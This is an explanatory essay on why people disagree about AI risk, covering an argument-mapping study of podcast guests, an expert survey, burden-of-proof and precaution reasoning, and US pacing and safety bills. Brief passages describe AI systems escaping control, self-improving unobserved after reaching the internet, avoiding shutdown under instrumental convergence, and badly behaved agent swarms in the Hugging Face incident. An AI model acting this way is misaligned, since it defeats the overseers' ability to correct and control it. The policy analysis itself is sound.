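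### What a podcast's guests disagreed about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for these five kinds of disagreement in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. The study covered nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, did the reading independently, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted each conclusion and its premises from the summaries. They labelled every premise by kind and added any that the argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions, about three-quarters of which relied on at least one unstated premise.

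The guests had reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person. They used the models to classify whether one person could hold both conclusions in each of the 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as incompatible, and the researchers then used them to search the arguments in those pairs for contradictory premises.

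Some contradictions only follow from others. The study calls a disagreement a root if it depends on no other, and derivative if it would disappear once the two people had settled its root. For existential risk, the roots divided as follows:

| Kind | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
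| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The right-hand column is the baseline. If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the two columns would match. Forecasts made up about a tenth of the guests' premises but a quarter of the roots of their disagreements, while facts made up well over a third of the premises but less than a fifth of the roots. The optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, so it isn't true that one side argues from evidence and the other from values.

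The method can find conflicts over values when they exist. When guests discussed AI companions and human relationships, values accounted for about 30% of the roots. For example, one guest cited data showing that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot. Without disputing those data, another guest argued from a preference for real human company.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun told Fridman that fears of catastrophe are overstated, and that developers can manage the risks by building AI gradually and developing countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

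- **Pace (a forecast).** LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, after systems about as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add protections along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually rewrite themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
- **Recovery (a causal claim).** LeCun thinks many groups will build AI, so good systems can be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy answers that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
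- **History (a fact).** LeCun says countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. For Yampolskiy, that record doesn't apply to a disaster from which nobody recovers.

The other four disagreements come from the one about pace. For instance, LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer by refining them over decades. Yampolskiy says permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. If LeCun came to believe that there would be no time for refinement, the turbojet comparison would no longer support his view. It is therefore better for them to argue about pace than about these comparisons, which they could debate indefinitely.

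This analysis is much clearer than two long interviews, but imperfect. Two of the three roots of the disagreement conflict with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they may be one question about whether people could recover from a failure. The two forecasts could also both be true, since a system might improve gradually and still rewrite itself.

The two conclusions may not conflict. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee safety forever and with LeCun that the risk is manageable. People think about flying this way. The remaining dispute would be about how much risk to accept. Koçak and colleagues say the two men's values don't clash because both consider extinction unacceptable, but people who agree on that may still accept very different probabilities of extinction.

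LeCun also said that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer. Yampolskiy didn't address this claim in his argument, so it isn't among the seven disagreements. It may be the most useful claim in either interview for judging the security dispute, because researchers can test it in an uplift trial.

### How far the finding can be trusted

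The share of factual disagreements is low partly because speakers tend to support their case with facts that nobody disputes. For example, one of Yampolskiy's factual premises is that perpetual motion is impossible, which LeCun would not contest. The low share therefore doesn't show that the two sides agree about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, complain that views vary widely even about things people can observe, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy.

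The sample also has limits. One host chose the guests and the questions. The interviews span eight years, so the models could pair a remark from 2018 with one from 2026 by someone who simply knew more by then. And the study covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may differ from the ones that convinced them.

Values are the hardest part to check because the guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the models filled them in. Koçak and colleagues argue that filling them in avoids mistaking silence for agreement, and point out that an experiment that brought opponents together for months also found little moral conflict. But a model may well fill the gap with a value that almost everyone shares, which would hide a real difference.

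Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries. They also didn't check the later steps, in which the models found contradictions and sorted them into roots and derivatives. For existential risk, the two models that worked independently both found a given conflict 74% of the time, and traced it to the same premises 60% of the time. That is decent agreement for a difficult task, but it doesn't show that the models were right.

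The biggest limitation here is that the models assigned only 23 conclusions to cybersecurity and 16 to biological weapons, compared with 209 to extinction and similar risks. We can therefore learn very little from the percentages about two of the three threats in the security dispute. The percentages also come mostly from arguments about whether a danger exists, whereas values would probably matter more in an argument about whether to ban something.

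The main result looks fairly solid within its subject. After allowing for the same conclusions appearing in many pairs, causal claims exceeded their baseline by 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points, and forecasts by 11.1 to 19.0. Someone trying to understand an argument about extinction should probably look first for disagreements over causal claims and forecasts.

### Do the doubters know the arguments?

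Another possibility is that sceptics have never come across the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. Field invited 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers.

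They rated their knowledge of four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the name for the "autonomous power" camp's argument that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

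People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Knowledge of the term therefore accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of −0.23), although Field calls the link between knowledge and concern strong. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors). Only 15% of those who knew this term agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

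Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it and learn the field's vocabulary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, while the academics' averaged 3.27. Most of these safety researchers had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also funded the survey. They presumably chose the field because they were concerned, and in a sample this small, a handful of them could produce much of the correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy check.

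The survey also included an experiment, which is a better way to identify causes. Respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, and no passage had a detectable effect. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, a good explanation should change some minds. Still, five minutes of reading is a weak test of that, and only 87 people got past this stage.

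Another result makes it harder to sort experts into believers and doubters. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

### When people are talking about different things

The Federation of American Scientists traces the split between the three camps it describes to six disagreements. Three are about whether AI can be an actor, what it resembles and how fast change will come. The camps also study different things, so one person may look at models' test scores and another at failed government software projects. They disagree about whether to wait for direct evidence of extreme risks, which might come too late. Finally, they use "safety" to mean different things: preventing accidents, stopping attackers,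 or controlling a system with goals of its own.

Several of these concern the meaning of words or the choice of subject, yet definitions made up only 4% of the roots of disagreement in the podcast study. Both accounts can be right, because Koçak and colleagues looked for premises that contradict each other. A claim about test scores doesn't contradict a claim about failed software projects, so they would find no disagreement there, even if the two speakers thought they disagreed.

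It also has no separate category for disputes about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, told Fridman that arguments for extinction by AI are untestable speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, described a specific sequence in which a system finds security flaws, reaches the internet, and improves itself where nobody is watching. The models labelled one root of this disagreement factual, but it is about which claims deserve consideration. The Hugging Face incident partly undercuts Andreessen's objection because it showed that at least the early steps in such a sequence can be tested, but it provided no evidence about the last step, unobserved self-improvement.

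Even when both sides are discussing the same thing, they may not share a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, treats recursive self-improvement as a crux in his dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is close, but they say it isn't a crux for them, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology and a better design can't remove them. Proof that AI can improve itself would therefore do little to change their view.

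They also disagreed about whether AI could greatly outperform people at forecasting world events. Alexander argued that there was no evolutionary pressure to make human brains as good at this as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. The two sides' forecasts seemed opposed partly because they defined human ability differently.

### Whether disagreement is itself a bad sign

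*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the lack of consensus as evidence that the field is immature. It argues that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas even Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, are divided over the risks of AI.

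Companies "grow" AI models by training them, and can make them more powerful without knowing how they work inside. The page argues that this makes AI an exception, because a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Scientists who don't understand a bomb, for example, can't build one. The page also acknowledges that expert disagreement doesn't prove the book's thesis.

The argument has some force, because disagreement among experts about whether they could control a system is a poor reason to feel safe. The podcast study gives it some support, since causal claims were the largest group of root disagreements about existential risk, and experiments would have settled more of them in a mature field. But experts in mature fields also disagree about forecasts that depend on what people will do, as economists do about recessions. The comparison with nuclear war also uses an easier question, about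 the damage from a weapon after someone has used it. Experts would probably agree much more about AI if they were asked whether a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous.

*If Anyone Builds It* is less fair when it says that scientists who dismiss the concerns offer little counterargument. The podcast study found 15 premises in LeCun's argument and eight in Yampolskiy's. Some of LeCun's premises may be wrong, but they are still a counterargument.

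### A procedure, and a trial of it on attackers and defenders

A reader can follow much the same steps as the models in the podcast study, with a pencil and only two arguments:

1. Write the two conclusions side by side, with the same actor, harm and date in each.
2. Ask whether one person could believe both. If so, they don't conflict.
3. List each side's premises in order, including the unstated ones, and find the earliest pair that can't both be true.
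4. Imagine that the two sides have settled that pair. Any disagreement that would remain has another root.

Predictions about whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity conflict only if they cover the same period. Rapid7 warns that attackers are outpacing traditional patching, while Schneier expects defenders to gain more in the long run. One person can hold both views, and Schneier more or less does, since he expects a dangerous period first. A pessimist and an optimist would contradict each other if the pessimist said criminals would break into more hospitals in 2028 than in 2025 and the optimist said they would break into fewer.

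| Question | Pessimist | Optimist | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will have the best models? | Criminals will be only a few months behind defenders | Defenders will stay at least a year ahead | Forecast |
| Which will come first, the fix or the attack? | Attackers will learn about flaws from new patches and exploit them before most hospitals install the patches | AI will help hospitals test and install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws | Causal claim |
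| How many hospital machines can't take updates? | Many | Few | Fact |

Both sides agree that AI finds flaws cheaply, so another announcement of a thousand new flaws shouldn't move either of them.

The first disagreement, about access to models, is separate from the second, about whether fixes arrive in time. If the optimist were right about access, the second would remain, because an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit a flaw that a patch has just revealed. The first would also remain if the optimist were right about fixes, since criminals with a strong model could still find flaws that nobody has patched. The third disagreement is mostly part of the second, because machines that can't take updates are an extreme case of the fix arriving too late.

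An invented example shows why the second root is hard to settle by argument alone. A hospital takes 30 days to install a patch, and criminals need 40 days to turn the patch into an attack, so the hospital is never exposed. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days after each patch. If AI also cuts the hospital's time to two days, it is exposed for one day, which is slightly worse than before AI even though it now installs patches 15 times faster. Finding out who is right requires measuring both times in real hospitals.

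The evidence from the Mythos dispute favours the pessimist on speed, because the model could exploit newly disclosed flaws within hours, while most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were apparently still unpatched in November. Yet attackers exploited very few of the flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, and the pessimist has to explain why. Both sides had assumed that criminals would exploit flaws once they could, so the table of disagreements doesn't include that premise. Shared premises are worth checking too, since they can also be false.

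The optimist's forecast about access also depends on what governments and companies do. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that help attackers and strengthening the use of AI in defence. If governments followed that advice, defenders might keep their lead because officials had acted on the pessimist's warning. Each side should therefore say which policy its forecast assumes.

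## What critics have to prove, and whether they must offer an alternative

Suppose a company plans to withhold the hospital-attacking model, and a critic objects, citing a trial in which novices with the model kept failing at one stage of the attack. The trial is evidence against premise 6. The company's head of safety replies, "What would you do instead?" That doesn't answer her objection, because the lack of a better plan doesn't make premise 6 true. But if she also says the company should release the model, she is making her own recommendation, and showing that one premise fails isn't enough to support it.

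People confuse three burdens in exchanges like this:

1. Anyone who makes a factual claim has to support it with evidence.
2. Anyone who recommends a policy has to show that it is worth its cost, even though some of the facts are uncertain.
3. Anyone who rejects a policy may have to say what should happen instead.

Almost everyone accepts that claims need evidence and policies need reasons, though people disagree about how much. They disagree more about whether critics must offer an alternative.

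### Evidence, and demands for more of it

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014), thought the burden of proof depends on the kind of conversation people are having. Someone who asserts a claim has to prove it, and so does someone who asserts the opposite, but someone who only doubts the claim doesn't have to prove anything. Walton treated deliberation, in which people decide together what to do, as a different kind of conversation from trying to prove a thesis.

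Critics who say only that nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra helps terrorists are expressing a doubt, and they need no experiment to justify it. If they claim that Astra doesn't help terrorists, a lack of evidence for danger supports them only if somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found the danger. The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to do this, so its result justifies doubt about the danger much better than it justifies reassurance.

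Bengio wants to put more of the burden on people who offer reassurance. He argues that because the stakes are so high, we should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He is right to ask for strong evidence there, since a false reassurance could be disastrous. But high stakes affect what we should do about a danger of a given likelihood, which is a matter for the second burden, and don't make the danger more likely. A critic who puts the risk at 3% can agree that there is something to worry about and still think a particular law is a mistake.

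*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) supports using evidence in policy, but argues that governments neglect certain risks if they set too high a standard of evidence for regulating. Researchers can more readily document harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and companies choose much of what they disclose. The paper also points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It concludes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and lists 15 ways to do so, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

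The tobacco comparison shows that people can demand evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that any particular critic is doing so. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was also much stronger in 1965 than the evidence on AI and biological weapons is now. The recommendation to adopt rules that would improve the evidence is stronger than the comparison, because someone who thinks the evidence is too weak has a special reason to support such rules. If she opposes them too, she should explain how she expects anyone to find out how serious the risk is.

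### How likely is likely enough

A government doesn't need proof of harm to justify a precaution, just as a homeowner doesn't need proof of a fire to buy a smoke alarm. A simple rule gives the probability it does need. If a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A policy that prevents a share *s* of that loss saves *p* × *L* × *s* on average. It is worth its cost *C* if it saves more than that, so a government should act if:

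*p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*)

Suppose withholding the hospital-attacking model would cost $1 billion, the attacks would cause $100 billion in losses, and withholding the model would prevent one fifth of those losses. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (100 × 0.2), or 5%. Withholding the model is worth the cost if the attacks would have a higher probability than that without the policy. All the figures must cover the same period.

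In this example, supporters of the policy only have to show that the probability of the attacks is above the 5% threshold, not that the attacks are likely. A critic can argue that the probability is below 5%, or that one of the inputs is wrong and the threshold should be higher, without having to show that the attacks are impossible. The table uses invented figures to show how far each input can move the threshold.

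| What someone might argue | Cost | Loss | Share prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1/5 | 5% |
| Most criminals would switch to another model | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1/50 | 50% |
| The loss would be no worse than NotPetya's | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1/5 | 50% |
| Hospitals and others would lose a valuable tool | $5 billion | $100 billion | 1/5 | 25% |
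| The attacks would spread around the world | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1/5 | 0.5% |
| The three objections in rows two to four are all right | $5 billion | $10 billion | 1/50 | None is high enough |

In the last row, the policy would save only $200 million even if the attacks were certain, so it could never be worth $5 billion. Two people can agree that the attacks have a 10% chance of happening and still disagree about the policy, because one has the first row in mind and the other the fourth. Probabilities for unprecedented events are unreliable, but applying the rule doesn't always require an exact one. If every serious estimate is above the threshold, or every one is below it, the choice is the same whichever estimate is used.

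A policy above its threshold is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best policy. If the attacks have a 10% probability, the expected loss is $10 billion. Withholding the model costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of that loss, a net gain of $1 billion. If hospital backups would cost $200 million and prevent 15% of the loss, they would save $1.5 billion, a net gain of $1.3 billion. A critic who mentions the backups has improved the decision, even though every premise in the case for withholding the model was true.

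But she hasn't shown that the company should release the model. The backups reduce the expected loss to $8.5 billion. If the company can also withhold the model, and doing so still prevents one fifth of the remaining loss, withholding saves another $1.7 billion, which is more than the $1 billion it costs.

### When the policy does harm, or the damage can't be undone

Besides costing money, a policy can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. If hospitals can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems, withholding it might add two percentage points to the chance of a separate $50 billion disaster. That is another $1 billion in expected losses, which doubles the policy's cost and raises the threshold from 5% to 10%.

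Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. If an intervention increases the harm it is supposed to reduce, no probability of that harm can justify it. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought would not change their minds about such a policy, and might strengthen their opposition. To persuade them, their opponents need to show that the policy would work.

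The rule has a different problem when the possible harm is extinction. If someone values the loss at $1,000 trillion, the threshold for the $1 billion policy falls to 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Almost any policy with a chance of preventing extinction then seems worth it, even if it contradicts another policy that also passes. For example, pausing AI might prevent a system from escaping control, while speeding it up might prevent a hostile state from building such a system first. Both policies pass, since nobody can say that either danger is less likely than one in 200,000.

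This problem is central to a long debate about the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at an environmental summit in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Most critics of AI regulation could accept that. The Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, goes much further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

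The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. If an AI company must prove that its model is safe before release, the same principle seems to require a regulator to prove that withholding a medical tool is safe. In Sunstein's view, people avoid this contradiction by paying attention only to the risks that frighten them.

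Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower version, under which people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when there are no reliable probabilities, the bad outcomes are realistic and unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk. For advanced AI, the dispute is mostly about the last condition. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and a person with one of those diseases cares a great deal about that. Bengio replies that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short delay better than a permanent ban, because a delay gives up less.

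Irreversibility can justify a delay even without a principle of this kind. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it could never take back. There is a 95% chance that the model is safe and would bring $2 billion in benefits, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would cause a loss of $30 billion. Publishing now is worth $1.9 billion minus $1.5 billion, or $400 million on average, so it looks worthwhile. But if the company could wait for a conclusive safety test, at a cost of $200 million, it would publish only if the model was safe. Waiting would then be worth $1.7 billion on average, after subtracting its cost. If the test took so long that waiting cost $1.6 billion, that figure would fall to $300 million, and the company should publish now.

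A pause is useful only if people use the time to learn or repair something, so it is fair to ask anyone who proposes one what that would be.

### "What would you do instead?"

A critic who finds a mistake doesn't have to offer an alternative, just as someone who finds an error in the calculations for a bridge doesn't have to design another bridge, and may know nothing about where the road should go. Much of the best criticism in this dispute is like that. Patrick Garrity's check on the severity ratings from Anthropic's model would be just as useful if he had no opinion on how governments should regulate hacking models.

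Requiring critics to offer an alternative can silence people who lack the resources to develop one. A company with thousands of employees can produce a detailed plan, while the outsider who spots its main fault may have only a weekend to work on it. If critics need a complete plan before they can object, only companies, governments and well-funded campaigns will be able to take part in the debate. The requirement also protects bad policies. When a frightened public feels that something must be done, the first proposal may pass because nobody has another, even if it would do more harm than good.

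Someone who asks "What would you do instead?" may also be assuming a danger that the critic denies. If the critic has shown that the danger probably doesn't exist, she doesn't need to offer another way to prevent it.

The best argument for requiring critics to offer an alternative is that rejecting a policy leaves another one in place. In the United States, that is mostly a set of voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an executive order of June 2026 that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. A critic who persuades Congress to reject a mandatory version has in effect chosen the voluntary one. She also needs objections that distinguish the two. It is true that a mandatory test could miss a dangerous model, but that objection also applies to a voluntary test.

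Criticism without alternatives can produce a result that nobody wants. Three legislators might all think the present rules are the worst option, but one wants outside audits, another wants a licence for each model, and the third wants a ban. If each finds real faults in the other two bills and votes against them, every bill loses by two votes to one, and the rules they all dislike stay in force. If they had to compare each bill with the present rules instead, all three bills would pass their first vote, and the legislators could then debate which was best.

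Not every critic should have to offer an alternative plan, but someone who rejects a policy should say what she expects to happen without it and why that would be no worse. She can defend doing nothing, as long as she counts its harms as carefully as the policy's. It would also help if she said which input to the decision rule she disputes, since "it costs too much" and "it wouldn't work" call for different replies.

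Critics with more power should have a heavier duty to offer an alternative. A virologist can correct a premise and stop there, but a senator who votes down a bill should propose something else, because she is responsible for the rules that remain and has staff who can write an amendment. Supporters of a policy should also have looked at the obvious alternatives before asking their critics for new ones.

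### Resilience as a critic's alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor do offer an alternative, which is to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They divide the measures into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, and the second builds the technical and political abilities that good defences require. The third helps however AI develops, and the fourth makes sense if AI remains under human control. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, partly by funding research on risks and monitoring them.

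They apply the idea to security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

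They would defend against cyber attacks by paying security experts to find flaws in more than technology companies' products, and by helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses test their systems with AI. They would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and many would help even if the attacker used none.

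They contrast this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep most people from getting powerful models. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. They think restrictions can delay the spread of similar abilities by a few months at most. If attacks were equally likely at any time over five years, a six-month delay would prevent about a tenth of the loss. In the hospital example, that would raise the threshold from 5% to 10%.

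But the value of those months depends on how defenders use them. If hospitals installed updates during the delay, the delay could prevent much more than a tenth. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think voluntary tests before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. So resilience and mild restrictions can support each other, and the main disagreement is about strict restrictions.

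They acknowledge in their essay that the weak point of resilience is its dependence on many agencies, legislatures and firms doing their jobs well. They say the American government is not known for this and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. A fair comparison has to consider both resilience and restriction as governments would carry them out. If resilience as Congress would fund it prevents only 5% of the loss, a clumsy restriction might still be better. They also discuss misuse by people, and their case needs more work to cover AI systems that act without authorization, although a well-defended hospital is also harder for such a system to break into.

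The critics, in turn, ask supporters of strict rules where they would stop. Would they ban open models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers can travel? If supporters can't say, the critics expect demands for government power to keep growing. The question is reasonable, because nobody can estimate the downsides of a policy with no stated limits. But the critics' own examples suggest that such powers don't always grow. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and later relented, and a 1995 bill against publishing bomb-making instructions became narrower before it passed.

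Someone who refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool would still have to argue against their policy, because the same policy can be defended on other grounds. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls their view "deeply wrong" but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

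### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

When people called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense. He writes that the question was always what they would do with the extra time, since models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He was asking supporters of a pause to show that it would prevent some of the harm, as supporters of any policy have to do.

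In September 2026 he had to answer the same question, because he was now calling for slower progress himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for the change. AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed him what a swarm of badly behaved agents might do with greater abilities. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run the laboratories better, make models' values match people's, understand what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

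His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, an idea he takes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States.

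Dave Karpf accepts that the race between companies is harmful, but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls the present race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes and argues that regulation should change what companies are rewarded for. His newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that outside evaluators at Anthropic would have no such power behind them. He doesn't offer a draft law, but his objection implies that an evaluator's findings should have legal consequences.

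Other critics doubt that a slowdown is possible. Olson reports that few people expect China to join a voluntary one. If China doesn't join, any attempt to control AI systems could lead to restrictions on Chinese open models, which many American businesses use because they are cheap. Amodei's supporters should count such restrictions as part of the policy's cost.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and that the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. It also reports that developers might have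 to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. These legal powers partly answer Karpf's objection.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. That commitment is useful, but nobody can hold him to it until he says what evidence would lead the company to stop.

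Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. Even if each wait delayed the next generation of models by its full length, gaining a year would take about four generations with 90-day waits and about six with 60-day waits. The waits are also meant to keep people involved in building each new model, so they may be worth having even if they gain little time. But they are a weak answer to the question Amodei asked in 2023, unless his safety thresholds cause much longer delays.

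Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed training its next model from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company may reasonably accept a shorter wait when its rivals have none. Still, the difference shows how little Amodei expects one company to do alone, which strengthens the case for a law that covers every company.

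Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies would go on taking the same risks with a stamp of approval. If they are right about the tests, Amodei's plan would prevent less harm than it seems to. But rejecting the tests without proposing an alternative leaves companies free to release untested models, so the objection supports halting development only if a halt can work. The researchers who favour a halt therefore have to answer Amodei's point about authoritarian states.

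### Who has to convince whom in Congress

Bills assign a practical burden of proof by setting what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If a law lets companies release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous, the model can be released while its safety is still uncertain. If the company must first show that the model is safe, the release has to wait.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican and Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would make developers of the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the duties depend on the developer's size. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, says the bill would hold companies and their licensed reviewers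 to one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block, and that no other federal agency could independently halt a model.

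This draft is so demanding because of the word "imminent", not the size of the harm. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft that defined catastrophic risk with the same figures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals will use a model to cause $100 billion of damage, but they need a year to prepare. The expected loss is $5 billion, yet a judge might well decide that the harm isn't imminent, and by the time it was, the criminals might already have what they needed.

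Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After reading Amodei's November essay, he said the draft did none of the sensible things the essay describes. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it. That would settle the matter better than arguing about the company's motives.

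Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the burden of proof almost entirely on developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place, and companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whatever evidence of safety developers offered. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term to include systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already do, which would make the ban far more restrictive than its name suggests.

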